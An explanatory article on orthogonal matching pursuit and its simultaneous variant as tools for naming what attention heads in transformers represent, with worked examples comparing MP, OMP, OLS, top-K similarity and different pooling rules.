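# Simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit as a way to explain neural representations

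## Representations, dictionaries and sparse sums

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) is an algorithm that rebuilds a vector as a weighted sum of a few other vectors, which it picks one at a time from a fixed list. Simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit (SOMP) does this for many vectors at once, using the same small set of picked vectors for all of them. Both come from signal processing. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, use them to describe what some part of a network represents. If every vector on the list has a name, the names of the picked vectors can serve as the description. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) ran SOMP on one component of the language model Mistral-7B as the model processed trivia questions. The top five entries were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". This suggests that the component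 deals with months, but it is harder to determine whether such a list explains the component than to compute the list.

### What one attention head adds

A neural network turns its input into numbers and transforms them in stages. The numbers at one stage form a vector with d entries, which is the network's representation of the input at that stage. The representations of n inputs at the same stage form the rows of an n × d matrix X.

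Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models, build their representations by addition. The model cuts the input into pieces (tokens for text, patches for an image), gives each piece a starting vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position on its own. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream and describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all previous layers.

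An attention layer in turn consists of several heads that work in parallel, and their outputs add up as well, although the usual way of writing the computation hides it. That way lines up the heads' result vectors r₁, r₂, … end to end and multiplies the long vector by one output matrix. But cut the matrix into blocks, one for each head, and the product becomes W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …, a plain sum with one term per head. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, write the whole model in this form:

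Y = X₀ + Σ Hᵢ + Σ Mⱼ

Here X₀ is the starting embedding, each Hᵢ is the output of one attention head, and each Mⱼ is the output of one MLP layer.

This is why it makes sense to study one head alone. If we run the network on n inputs and record what the head adds each time, the records form an n × d matrix that contains no other head's addition. There is also some reason to hope for a short description of this matrix, because a head works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions according to Elhage and colleagues, and its block of the output matrix then maps the result into a residual stream that may have thousands. Heads also seem to specialise. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) reviews work that found heads that track position, capture syntactic relations or attend to rare words, along with many heads that researchers could remove with little loss of performance.

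Transformers rescale the sum before they use it (layer normalisation), and the scale depends on the sum itself, so the split into separate contributions holds only up to that factor. The sum also covers only direct contributions. A head in an early layer changes the input of every later layer, but its own term doesn't include those effects. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, deliberately set these indirect effects aside when they decomposed the image model CLIP. They then measured how much the direct terms matter by replacing some of them with their averages over a dataset. Replacing the direct terms of all MLP layers lowered the accuracy of one version of CLIP on the ImageNet classification task from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to every attention layer except the last four also made little difference.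 The late heads are therefore the place to look for direct effects in CLIP, though the MLP layers may still matter a great deal through their effect on the input to those heads.

### Features as directions

A head output is a list of numbers, and describing it in words requires an assumption about how the numbers encode meaning. The usual assumption is that features of the input, such as redness or being in French, correspond to directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if each feature i has a direction vᵢ and the vector for an input equals f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i in that input. The network can compute the strengths in any way, however complicated, as long as the step from strengths to vector is linear. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man"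 plus "woman" is near the vector for "queen".

Many results fit this picture, but it is easy to overstate. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a particular model, a location in that model, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Some features may not lie along single directions.

A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may have use for far more features than that. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap a little. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks, one of which had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present in most inputs, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other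 three. When the features were rare, it represented more than two in overlapping directions, which caused little interference because rare features seldom occur together.

When feature directions overlap, an absent feature can appear to be present. If five directions are spread evenly over a plane, neighbours are 72° apart. A vector that contains only the first feature, at strength 1, then has a dot product of about 0.31 with each neighbour, so testing the features one at a time by dot product will show traces of two that are absent. The overlaps can be smaller in high-dimensional spaces, which have room for very many almost perpendicular directions, but they never vanish once features outnumber dimensions. How far real networks behave like the toy ones is an open question, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. If they do, candidate features have to be treated as competing explanations of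 the same vector, because scoring each one on its own is not enough.

### Atoms, coefficients and the part left over

Signal processing has a vocabulary for this competition. A dictionary D is a matrix whose m rows are the candidate vectors, and each row is an atom. A reconstruction of x gives every atom a coefficient and adds up the results: wD = w₁D₁ + … + wₘDₘ. If most of the coefficients are zero the sum is sparse, and the atoms with non-zero coefficients make up its support. The residual is x − wD, the part that the reconstruction misses. (It has nothing to do with the residual stream beyond an unlucky coincidence of names.)

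A three-dimensional example shows how representations, dictionaries and sparse sums fit together. Three atoms of length 1 start at the corner of a room, with "red" pointing along one edge of the floor, "round" along the other, and "shiny" straight up. The vector to explain is x = (3, 4, 0.5). These atoms can rebuild it only as 3 red + 4 round + 0.5 shiny, which uses all three. Now suppose the dictionary also has a fourth atom, "apple", which lies flat on the floor at (0.6, 0.8, 0). Five times "apple" gives (3, 4, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0, 0.5). The residual has 0.25 of the 25.25 units of squared length in x, or about 1%, so "apple" alone accounts for about 99%.

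A support of one atom defines a line, and a support of two atoms defines a plane. The best reconstruction is the point on that line or plane nearest to x, and the residual is perpendicular to the line or plane.

Adding the fourth atom, "apple", also means that x can be written in more than one way. Both 3 red + 4 round + 0.5 shiny and 5 apple + 0.5 shiny equal x exactly, and so does any weighted average of the two, so there are infinitely many exact answers. A preference for short sums selects 5 apple + 0.5 shiny. The description therefore depends on the dictionary as well as on the vector. If "apple" is removed, the same x is described as red and round again.

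With n vectors in place of one, the usual measure of success is explained variance. Write x̄ for the average of the rows of X, and P for the projection onto the space that the chosen atoms span. Then

explained variance = Σ ‖P(xᵢ − x̄)‖² / Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Gandelsman and colleagues use the numerator, divided by n, as their objective; dividing by the total turns it into a share between 0 and 1. Subtracting the average matters. Suppose a head adds nearly the same large vector for every input. An atom that points along this constant would account for almost all of the squared length and yet reveal nothing about how the head responds to one input as opposed to another.

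### The K-sparse problem

For a single vector x, the task is to choose w to minimise ‖x − wD‖, with at most K non-zero entries in w. Once the support of w is known, ordinary least squares gives the best coefficients, so the difficulty lies in choosing the support.

Trying every support is infeasible. A dictionary of 10,000 atoms has about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ subsets of size five, and a computer that fitted a million of them per second would take about 26,000 years. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ subsets of size ten.

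A cleverer search could skip most of those subsets, but we have strong reason to doubt that any method is fast on every dictionary. Natarajan proved in 1995 that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would yield fast methods for a huge class of problems where nobody has found one. The proof starts from a puzzle already known to be hard, which asks whether some of the triples in a given collection cover each of d objects exactly once. Each triple becomes an atom with a 1 at its three objects and 0 elsewhere, x consists entirely of 1s, and K = d/3 atoms are allowed. Together those atoms have d non-zero entries, just enough to fill x if no two atoms overlap, so a perfect reconstruction exists only when the puzzle has a solution.

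Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help either, at least in the worst case. When the puzzle has a solution, the smallest error is zero, so a method guaranteed to come within a factor of 100 of the smallest error would still have to reach zero. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019), in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, revised the existing proofs and extended the result to sums with non-negative coefficients, so forbidding negative amounts of "apple" does not make the general problem easy. Jokar and Pfetsch (2007), in *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, found exact solutions with branch-and-cut, a search that rules out whole families of supports at a time, but such methods are practical only for small instances.

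One of the two usual ways to avoid this problem is greedy selection, which OMP and SOMP use. It builds the support one atom at a time, each time adding the atom that best matches what is still unexplained. Choosing five atoms from a list of 10,000 then takes about 50,000 comparisons.

The alternative is to drop the hard limit K and charge for the size of the coefficients, by minimising

½‖x − wD‖² + λ(|w₁| + … + |wₘ|)

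The sum of absolute values is the ℓ1 norm of w, and λ sets its weight in the objective. This problem is convex, so standard solvers can find its minimum without searching through supports. The penalty also produces exact zeros, because any atom whose dot product with the residual at the solution is smaller than λ in absolute value gets a coefficient of 0. The drawbacks are that λ controls the number of atoms only indirectly and that the penalty shrinks the coefficients of the atoms it keeps. A method that takes K = 5 as an input is a more natural fit for someone who wants the five best words for a head.

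### Where the atoms come from

The dictionary D, which we have so far treated as given, can also be learned. In sparse coding, as *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes it, learning estimates the dictionary from data, inference finds the coefficients for each input, and errors in either can make the other less accurate. The best-known current example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary from a model's own representations. A learned dictionary can follow the directions the network uses, but its atoms are unlabelled, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one stands for. A dictionary fixed in advance has labelled atoms but may not include those directions.

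The first of two main sources of named atoms is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training raises the cosine similarity (the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths) between an image and its own text, and lowers it between an image and the other texts in the batch. After training, the text encoder can turn any phrase, such as "a photo with the letter V", into a vector that serves as an atom.

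This works for single heads too. The last step of CLIP's image encoder is a linear projection into the shared space, so each head's output can be projected separately and the results summed. The dot product of a projected head output with a text vector roughly measures how far the head moves the image's representation towards that text. Basile and colleagues note in the *ResiDual* paper that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy clearly separate regions of that space. A phrase may still mark a useful direction in which images differ, even if no image lies near the phrase.

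Language models already contain a dictionary, the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model computes the dot product of its final vector with each row. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the probability of token y in context x as proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final vector (not the penalty weight above) and γ(y) is the token's row. A token's row is therefore the direction that raises its score. Since the final vector is a sum, the dot product of one head output with that row is the head's direct contribution to the score, again up to normalisation. The list of months from Mistral-7B uses this dictionary. Its tokens serve as ready-made descriptions, though many are fragments of words and make poor labels.

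The rows of the unembedding matrix are directions for output, but a head may serve another purpose. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that, in large models, token embeddings and unembeddings sit mostly in a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. A head that writes to the remaining dimensions for later layers to use could be doing something quite specific that no short list of tokens would capture.

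## How orthogonal matching pursuit explains one vector

OMP works in rounds, starting with an empty support, so the residual r is initially the whole vector x. In each round, it computes the dot product of r with every atom and adds the atom with the largest absolute dot product to the support. It then refits the coefficients of all the atoms in the support by least squares and subtracts the new reconstruction from x to get the next residual. It stops when the support has K atoms or when the length of the residual is at most a target ε.

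```
input:  vector x, atoms D₁ … Dₘ of length 1, limit K, target ε
S ← empty support
r ← x
while S has fewer than K atoms and ‖r‖ > ε:
    j ← the atom outside S with the largest |r · Dⱼ|
    add j to S
    w ← the coefficients on S that minimise ‖x − w D_S‖
    r ← x − w D_S
output: S, w, r
```

Here D_S contains only those rows of D that are in the support.

When every atom has length 1, the dot product r · Dⱼ is the coefficient that atom j would get if we used it alone to explain r, and its square is the amount by which the squared length of r would then fall. So OMP picks the atom that would reduce the length of r the most on its own. A negative dot product is as useful as a positive one of the same magnitude, because coefficients can be negative.

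The stopping rule affects how we should read the result. With a fixed K, OMP normally returns K atoms for any vector, even one made of random numbers, so we need the length of the final residual to judge the list. With a fixed ε, the number of atoms varies, and a long list suggests that the dictionary suits the vector poorly. Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, also stop when the best score falls below a small threshold, since no remaining atom can then reduce the residual much. As *Matrix-wise ℓ0-constrained Sparse Nonnegative Least Squares* (2020) points out, a run with limit K also produces an answer for every smaller limit, because the support after i rounds has i atoms. A single run therefore shows how the error falls as the list grows.

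### Two atoms that overlap

Suppose a dictionary has three atoms of length 1, a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1), and the vector to explain is x = 2a + b = (2.6, 0.8, 0). The dot products of x with a, b and c are 2.6, 2.2 and 0, so OMP picks a first and gives it the coefficient 2.6. The residual is (0, 0.8, 0), whose dot products with the atoms are 0, 0.64 and 0, so OMP picks b next.

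*Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* (Mallat and Zhang, 1993) introduced matching pursuit (MP), the simpler algorithm that OMP modifies, as a way to write signals as sums of waveforms. MP makes the same two choices as OMP here, but it never refits the coefficients. It uses the dot product 0.64 as the coefficient of b, subtracts 0.64b from the residual, and is left with (−0.384, 0.288, 0), which has length 0.48. This new residual has a dot product of −0.384 with a, so MP has to correct the coefficient of a, which disturbs the fit of b.

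| Round | MP picks | MP's coefficients (a, b) | MP's residual | OMP's coefficients (a, b) | OMP's residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 2.6, 0 | 0.8 | 2.6, 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | b | 2.6, 0.64 | 0.48 | 2, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | a | 2.216, 0.64 | 0.288 | finished | |
| 4 | b | 2.216, 0.870 | 0.173 | | |

MP's coefficients approach 2 and 1 but never reach them. From the second round on, each round multiplies the length of the residual by 0.6, the cosine similarity between a and b, so it takes about nine rounds to shrink the residual a hundredfold. If the two atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.95, as two near-synonyms might, that would take about 90 rounds.

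OMP finishes in two rounds because it accounts for the overlap between a and b. We can split b into a part along a and a part perpendicular to it: b = 0.6a + (0, 0.8, 0). The residual after the first round equals the perpendicular part, so the coefficient of b must be 1. But adding b also adds 0.6a to the reconstruction, so the coefficient of a has to drop from 2.6 to 2. Pati and colleagues use the same method for the general refit. They express each new atom in terms of the old ones plus a remainder, use the remainder to find the new coefficient, and then correct the old coefficients.

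So a's first-round coefficient of 2.6 included 0.6 that came from b. A coefficient measures an atom's share only relative to the other atoms in the support, and it can change whenever another atom joins.

Pati and colleagues presented OMP as a modification of Mallat and Zhang's algorithm, and Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, also developed an orthogonalised version. Statisticians already had similar methods. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, traces MP to projection pursuit regression and names a 1989 paper by Chen, Billings and Luo as apparently the earliest reference for OMP. *Matrix-wise ℓ0-constrained Sparse Nonnegative Least Squares* instead credits Chen and colleagues' 1989 work with orthogonal least squares, a closely related method that can choose different atoms. Because an algorithm's name doesn't reliably identify its selection rule, anyone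 who wants to reproduce a list of atoms should check the rule itself.

### Why no atom comes back

After each refit, the residual is perpendicular to every atom in the support, because the refit chooses the coefficients that make the squared error as small as possible. If a chosen atom of length 1 still had a dot product of 0.1 with the residual, raising its coefficient by 0.1 would reduce the squared error by another 0.01, so the refit would not have found the minimum.

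OMP can't select an atom whose dot product with the residual is zero unless every other atom's is also zero, and in that case no atom can reduce the residual further. OMP therefore never picks the same atom twice, so K rounds give K different names, and each round adds a new direction to the span of the support. If the dictionary spans a space of d dimensions, the residual must reach zero after at most d rounds. This bound has little practical value for explanations, because a list of, say, 4,000 words is too long to be useful.

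MP's residual is only guaranteed to be perpendicular to the atom it picked last, not to the earlier ones. In the example, the residual after round 2 is perpendicular to b but has a dot product of −0.384 with a. How much this matters depends on the dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which builds MP into a network that learns its own atoms from neural representations, reports that the residuals were often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier choices too. But training had adapted those atoms to MP. A list of English words has not been adapted this way, so we have less reason to expect nearly perpendicular residuals with it.

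### The cost of a round

Scoring the atoms in each round takes one multiplication for each number in the dictionary. With 10,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, that is 10 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

The refit adds very little to this when the support is small. Sturm and Christensen (2012), in *Comparison of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit Implementations*, estimate that refitting k atoms from scratch takes about dk + dk² + k³ operations, leaving out constant factors. For k = 5 and d = 1,000, this is about 30,000 operations, or 0.3% of the number needed for scoring. The refit takes as many operations as the scoring only when the support has nearly 100 atoms.

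For longer lists, faster methods save work from one round and reuse it in the next. Computing the dot products between all pairs of atoms in advance also lets OMP update its scores with about mk operations instead of md, but the table has m² entries, or 100 million in this example. This is useful mainly when many vectors are explained with the same dictionary. Sturm and Christensen compared three of these faster implementations with the naive one and found that rounding errors stayed insignificant in all of them, and that which one was fastest depended on the size of the problem.

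OMP's extra computation was a more serious objection in 1993. Pati and colleagues tested both algorithms on two signals with a dictionary of 351 waveforms. On one signal, OMP needed far fewer rounds than MP but three to eight times as much computation to reach a given error. The other signal was an exact sum of three atoms, which OMP found in three rounds, while MP needed about 20 times as much computation. Two signals are too few to support a general rule, but the second resembles an explanation in a handful of words. When the list is short and the dictionary is large, both algorithms spend most of their computation on scoring, so reducing the work of the refit would save little.

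### Orthogonal least squares

OMP ranks the candidates as if each had to explain the residual alone, and then it fits the winner together with all the earlier atoms. The ranking can therefore differ from the improvement that OMP actually gets. To see by how much, call uⱼ the part of atom j that lies outside the span of the current support. Since the residual is perpendicular to that span, only uⱼ contributes to the dot product r · Dⱼ, and if atom j joins the support, the refit lowers the squared error by

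(r · Dⱼ)² / ‖uⱼ‖²

OMP picks the atom with the largest numerator, whereas orthogonal least squares (OLS) picks the one with the largest ratio, or equivalently the largest |r · Dⱼ| / ‖uⱼ‖. In each round, OLS therefore takes the atom that leaves the smallest error. If the atoms all have length 1, the two algorithms make the same first choice, because the support is still empty and uⱼ is the whole atom. If the atoms are also perpendicular to one another, the algorithms make the same choice in every round.

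A fourth atom, e = (0, 0.96, 0.28), is enough to separate them in our example. Both algorithms still begin with a, which leaves the residual (0, 0.8, 0). In the second round the candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Dot product with residual (OMP's score) | Length outside the span of a | OLS's score | Residual after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| e | 0.768 | 1 | 0.768 | 0.224 |
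| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

OLS picks b and recovers x = 2a + b exactly. OMP picks e because b's overlap with a lowers its score. OMP has no step that removes an atom, so e stays. In the third round it adds c and ends with 2.6a + 0.83e − 0.23c, which also reconstructs x exactly but uses three atoms and leaves out b. Whether greedy selection can fail this way depends on how much the atoms overlap, and Tropp proved conditions that rule it out.

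OLS looks better here, but it takes more computation than OMP. According to Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011), in *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares*, OMP solves one least-squares problem per round, while OLS solves one for every atom not yet in the support. Implementations can reuse much of the work between those problems, which reduces the difference in computation but doesn't remove it. Soussen and colleagues also note that the two algorithms behave alike when the dictionary's atoms are nearly perpendicular, since every ‖uⱼ‖ is then close to 1, and can differ substantially when they aren't. A dictionary of words or phrases will usually contain many close neighbours, so this difference in behaviour matters for explanations.

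But a smaller error doesn't always make a better explanation. Suppose that "car" is in the support and only a tenth of the length of "automobile" lies outside the span. OLS can still pick "automobile" if that small part points along the residual. To shorten the residual by 1, "automobile" would need a coefficient of 10, and the coefficient of "car" would have to fall by almost 10 to cancel the part of "automobile" inside the span. The fit would be good, but two words with nearly the same meaning would have large coefficients, possibly of opposite sign. OMP is less likely to produce such pairs, because its score for "automobile" shrinks as the part outside the span shrinks.

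### Length and sign

The meaning of OMP's score depends on atoms having length 1. If we made b three times as long, its dot product with x would rise from 2.2 to 6.6, and b would beat a in the first round. With K = 1, the explanation would change from a to b and the residual would double from 0.8 to 1.6, even though every atom still points the same way. OLS isn't affected, because its score divides the dot product by a length that also triples.

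The usual remedy is to rescale the atoms to length 1 first, or to divide each score by the atom's length, as Sturm and Christensen do. For a language model's unembedding matrix, whether to rescale depends on the goal. The matrix's rows can have different lengths, and a longer row turns the same head output into a larger change in the token's score. Ranking by the plain dot product keeps this effect, so it should be used to find which token scores a head raises most. Someone looking for the directions that make up the head output should rescale, because otherwise rows will be favored for being long.

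The signs of coefficients are more likely to mislead, because they disappear when we reduce the result to a list of names. An atom can enter the support because x points away from it. If "hot" has a coefficient of −2, we would be wrong to report that the vector is about heat. We can't replace "hot" with "cold" either, because the negative of a text vector may not be the vector of any phrase.

An atom can also get a negative coefficient when the vector doesn't point away from it. In the example with four atoms, c ended with a coefficient of −0.23 although x is perpendicular to c. The algorithm added c to cancel e's component along c, which x lacks. Someone who sees only the chosen atoms and their coefficients can't tell this correction from a genuine part of the description.

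One response is to forbid negative coefficients. The non-negative version of OMP makes two changes, which *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (2019) sets out in pseudocode: it picks the atom with the largest positive dot product, and it refits under the constraint that no coefficient falls below zero. After a and e are in the support of our example, the dot products of b and c with the residual are 0.05 and −0.215. Ordinary OMP takes c, and the non-negative version takes b. The refit then gives a the coefficient 2, b the coefficient 1 and e the coefficient 0, so e drops out of the sum and the correct answer appears after all. (The example is kind to the constraint, because the true coefficients are positive.)

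The constrained refit takes more computation than ordinary least squares. *A Compressed Sensing Approach to Pooled RT-PCR Testing for COVID-19 Detection* (2020) uses it anyway, with a fast implementation, in an application where negative amounts make no sense. It is less clear that the constraint suits neural representations. If we first subtract the average over many inputs, a negative coefficient on "red" may simply mean that this input is less red than usual, which is a good description. The constraint would force OMP to describe the same fact with other words or leave it in the residual.

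### Order and coefficients

Choosing atoms by positive dot products doesn't guarantee nonnegative coefficients in OMP, because an ordinary refit can later turn an old coefficient negative. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) selects atoms by the largest signed score, which works because its method is based on MP, where the score itself is the amount added to the coefficient.

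Suppose we have three atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog". "Pet" has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with each of the other two, "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular, and x = cat + dog − 0.1 pet. The dot product of x with "pet" is 1.3, and with "cat" and "dog" it is 0.93 each, so OMP picks "pet" first. In the second round "cat" and "dog" tie, and we can pick "cat".

| K | pet | cat | dog | Squared length left in the residual |
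|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | | | 2.3% |
| 2 | 1.27 | 0.04 | | 2.3% |
| 3 | −0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

OMP picked the atom "pet" first, and "pet" led by a wide margin for two rounds, but it ends with a small negative coefficient. All the dot products were positive at the moment of selection. "Pet" is the main item of the explanation if we sort the atoms by the order in which they entered, but a minor correction if we sort them by the size of their final coefficients.

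I don't think either reading is wrong. "Pet" alone reproduces almost 98% of the squared length of x, and for many purposes it is the best one-word description. But the order of entry shows which atom helped most given the atoms before it, while the final coefficients show what the finished sum contains. The non-negative version would set "pet" to zero in the third round and give "cat" and "dog" 0.93 each. Those two words would leave only about 0.01% of the squared length unexplained, without a third word to correct them.

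### Top-K similarity and near-synonyms

A much simpler way to find K words for a vector is to compute the dot product of x with every atom once and take the K highest. With atoms of length 1, this gives the K atoms most similar to x. It needs no residual and no refit. Its first atom is the same as OMP's (if we ignore signs in both), and the difference appears from the second atom on.

If a stands for "car" and b for "red" in the original example, x is two parts "car" and one part "red". Another vector, "automobile" = (0.96, 0, 0.28), has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "car". The dot products with x are 2.6 for "car", 2.50 for "automobile" and 2.2 for "red", so the top two are "car" and "automobile". Even with the best coefficients, this pair leaves a residual of length 0.8, the same as "car" alone. OMP subtracts the contribution of "car" first, which leaves a residual whose dot product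 with "automobile" is zero. It then selects "red", and "car" and "red" together reproduce x exactly.

Top-K similarity tends to fill a list with near-synonyms because atoms close to the best match are also close to x. OMP scores an atom only on how well it matches the part of x that the support doesn't already cover. Costa and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on images of handwritten digits. The dictionary atoms of their MP-based autoencoder overlapped more than those of the others, but the atoms it selected for a given image overlapped less. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because each autoencoder also learned its own dictionary.

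A corresponding weakness of OMP's lists is that an atom can match x well and still be left out. "Automobile" has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with x and "red" has 0.81, but OMP reports "red" and omits "automobile". A tiny difference in the first round can also determine which of two near-synonyms OMP selects, and the other may then not appear at all. A reader who sees only the selected one may give too much weight to its exact wording.

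Repetition can be useful. If the ten atoms most similar to x are all words for vehicles, we can be fairly confident about the theme, whereas ten atoms that each cover a different part of x may be hard to summarise. Some users therefore prefer a more unified list, and a variant called COMP is designed to select coherent atoms. Top-K similarity may be enough to name the strongest theme in a vector, and it makes sense to print its list next to OMP's. To find out what else the vector contains, we need a method that first removes what the earlier words explain.

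## How the simultaneous variant chooses one set of atoms for many examples

An attention head adds a different vector for every input, so a description of the head has to cover many vectors. SOMP returns one list of atoms for all the rows of X, whereas running OMP on each row separately would give 1,000 lists for 1,000 trivia questions, which we would then have to merge. SOMP searches for a coefficient matrix W such that X ≈ WD and only K of the m columns of W are nonzero.

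Row i of W holds the coefficients of example i, and column j holds the coefficients of atom j in all n examples. A column of zeros means no example uses that atom. All examples share one support, but each has its own coefficients. The atom "December" could have the coefficient 2.1 in one example, −0.3 in another and 0 in a third.

The aim is to minimise ‖X − WD‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The squared error is the sum of the squared residual lengths of the n examples. With n = 1 this is the K-sparse problem for a single vector, so the general problem is at least as hard. SOMP therefore takes the same greedy shortcut as OMP.

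### The algorithm

Tropp, Gilbert and Strauss (2005), in *Algorithms for Simultaneous Sparse Approximation*, proposed SOMP as a generalisation of OMP, and they credit Chen and Huo with introducing an identical algorithm independently. In the notation used here, it runs as follows:

```
input:  examples X with n rows, atoms D₁ … Dₘ of length 1, limit K
S ← empty support
R ← X
while S has fewer than K atoms:
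    for each atom j outside S:
        score(j) ← |r₁ · Dⱼ| + … + |rₙ · Dⱼ|
    add the atom with the highest score to S
    W ← the coefficients on S that minimise ‖X − W D_S‖
    R ← X − W D_S
output: S, W, R
```

Here rᵢ is row i of R, the residual of example i. SOMP follows the same rounds as OMP, except that it scores each atom by summing the absolute values of its dot products with all the residuals, and then refits all n examples.

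The refit consists of n separate least-squares problems that use the same atoms, because the squared error is a sum with one term per example and each row of W affects only its own term. The examples influence one another only through the score. As in OMP, the refit ensures that the algorithm never selects the same atom twice.

Tropp and colleagues allow the same stopping rules as for OMP, but the length of R and the highest score both grow with the number of examples. If we duplicate every row of X, every score doubles while the explanation stays the same, so a threshold that suits 1,000 examples is wrong for 2,000.

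### How pooling decides the word

Turning n dot products into one score is called pooling, and a sum of absolute values is only one way to do it. Suppose that d = 2 and the dictionary has three atoms: "July" = (1, 0), "December" = (0, 1) and "month" = (1, 1)/√2. There are two examples, (1, 0.2), which is mostly July, and (0.2, 1), which is mostly December. The first-round scores under four pooling rules are:

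| Pooling rule | July | December | month | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.70 | month |
| Sum of squares | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.44 | month |
| Maximum absolute value | 1 | 1 | 0.85 | July or December |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | July or December |

The two sums favour "month" because it matches both examples fairly well. The maximum rule picks the atom that best matches any single example. The variance rule, which the TextSpan algorithm for CLIP uses, favours atoms whose dot products differ between examples. "Month" has the same dot product with both, so its variance is zero.

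If K = 1, "month" is the better choice by squared error, because it leaves 31% of the total squared length unexplained, whereas "July" leaves 50%. If K = 2, any two of the three atoms span the plane and reproduce both examples exactly, so all pairs have the same error, but they give different explanations. The maximum and variance rules select "July" and "December", with coefficients of 1 and 0.2. The sum rules select "month" first, after which "July" and "December" tie. If "July" is chosen, the December example becomes 1.41 month − 0.8 July, which is exact, but few readers would recognise it as a description of December.

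The sum of absolute values and the sum of squares are both cases of the score |r₁ · Dⱼ|ᵖ + … + |rₙ · Dⱼ|ᵖ, with p = 1 and p = 2. As p grows, the ranking of atoms approaches the one given by the maximum rule. According to Tropp and colleagues, a small p favours atoms that contribute to many examples, even if only a little to each, and a large p favours atoms that contribute a lot to one. They recommend p = 1 when the same atoms suit all the examples, and think a larger p may work better when the best atoms differ somewhat between examples.

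If the atoms are perpendicular, a feature with strength s in a share q of the n examples scores nqsᵖ. To match the score of a feature that has strength 1 in every example, a feature that occurs in 1% of them needs a strength of 100 under p = 1, 10 under p = 2, and 1 under the maximum rule. But under the maximum rule, one unusual example can determine the choice.

The original rule, p = 1, also doesn't quite match the error SOMP is supposed to reduce. Suppose feature A has strength 0.5 in 90 of 100 examples and feature B has strength 3 in the other 10. The sum of absolute values is 45 for A and 30 for B, so SOMP picks A, which leaves 80% of the squared length unexplained. The sum of squares is 22.5 for A and 90 for B, so picking B would leave only 20% unexplained. Tropp and colleagues suggest that their algorithm may suit a slightly different measure of error.

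In *Head Pursuit*, Basile and colleagues use the sum of absolute values, but their list for the months head in Mistral-7B contains the names of five months and not the word "month". The rows of the unembedding matrix are probably not arranged as in the toy example, where the general word lies exactly between the specific ones, so we can't assume that a dictionary places general words at the centre of their instances.

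Longer examples also have more influence on which atoms are chosen. If a head adds a vector ten times as long for one prompt as for the others, that prompt counts ten times as much under p = 1 and a hundred times as much under p = 2. Rescaling the rows of X to equal length would remove this imbalance, but would also give full weight to prompts on which the head does almost nothing.

### Principal component analysis with named directions

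The sum of squares has a compact form. If we treat Dⱼ as a row vector, the dot products of atom j with the n residuals are the entries of RDⱼᵀ, and the sum of their squares is

Σᵢ (rᵢ · Dⱼ)² = (RDⱼᵀ)ᵀ(RDⱼᵀ) = Dⱼ RᵀR Dⱼᵀ

The matrix RᵀR is d × d, however many examples there are. Each entry is the sum, over all examples, of the product of two residual coordinates. Dividing RᵀR by n gives the second-moment matrix of the residuals, and the score depends on the examples only through RᵀR.

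The same is true in later rounds. If P is the projection onto the span of the support, the refit leaves the residual R = X(I − P), and therefore RᵀR = (I − P)XᵀX(I − P). So XᵀX and the dictionary together determine every choice of atom, apart from ties.

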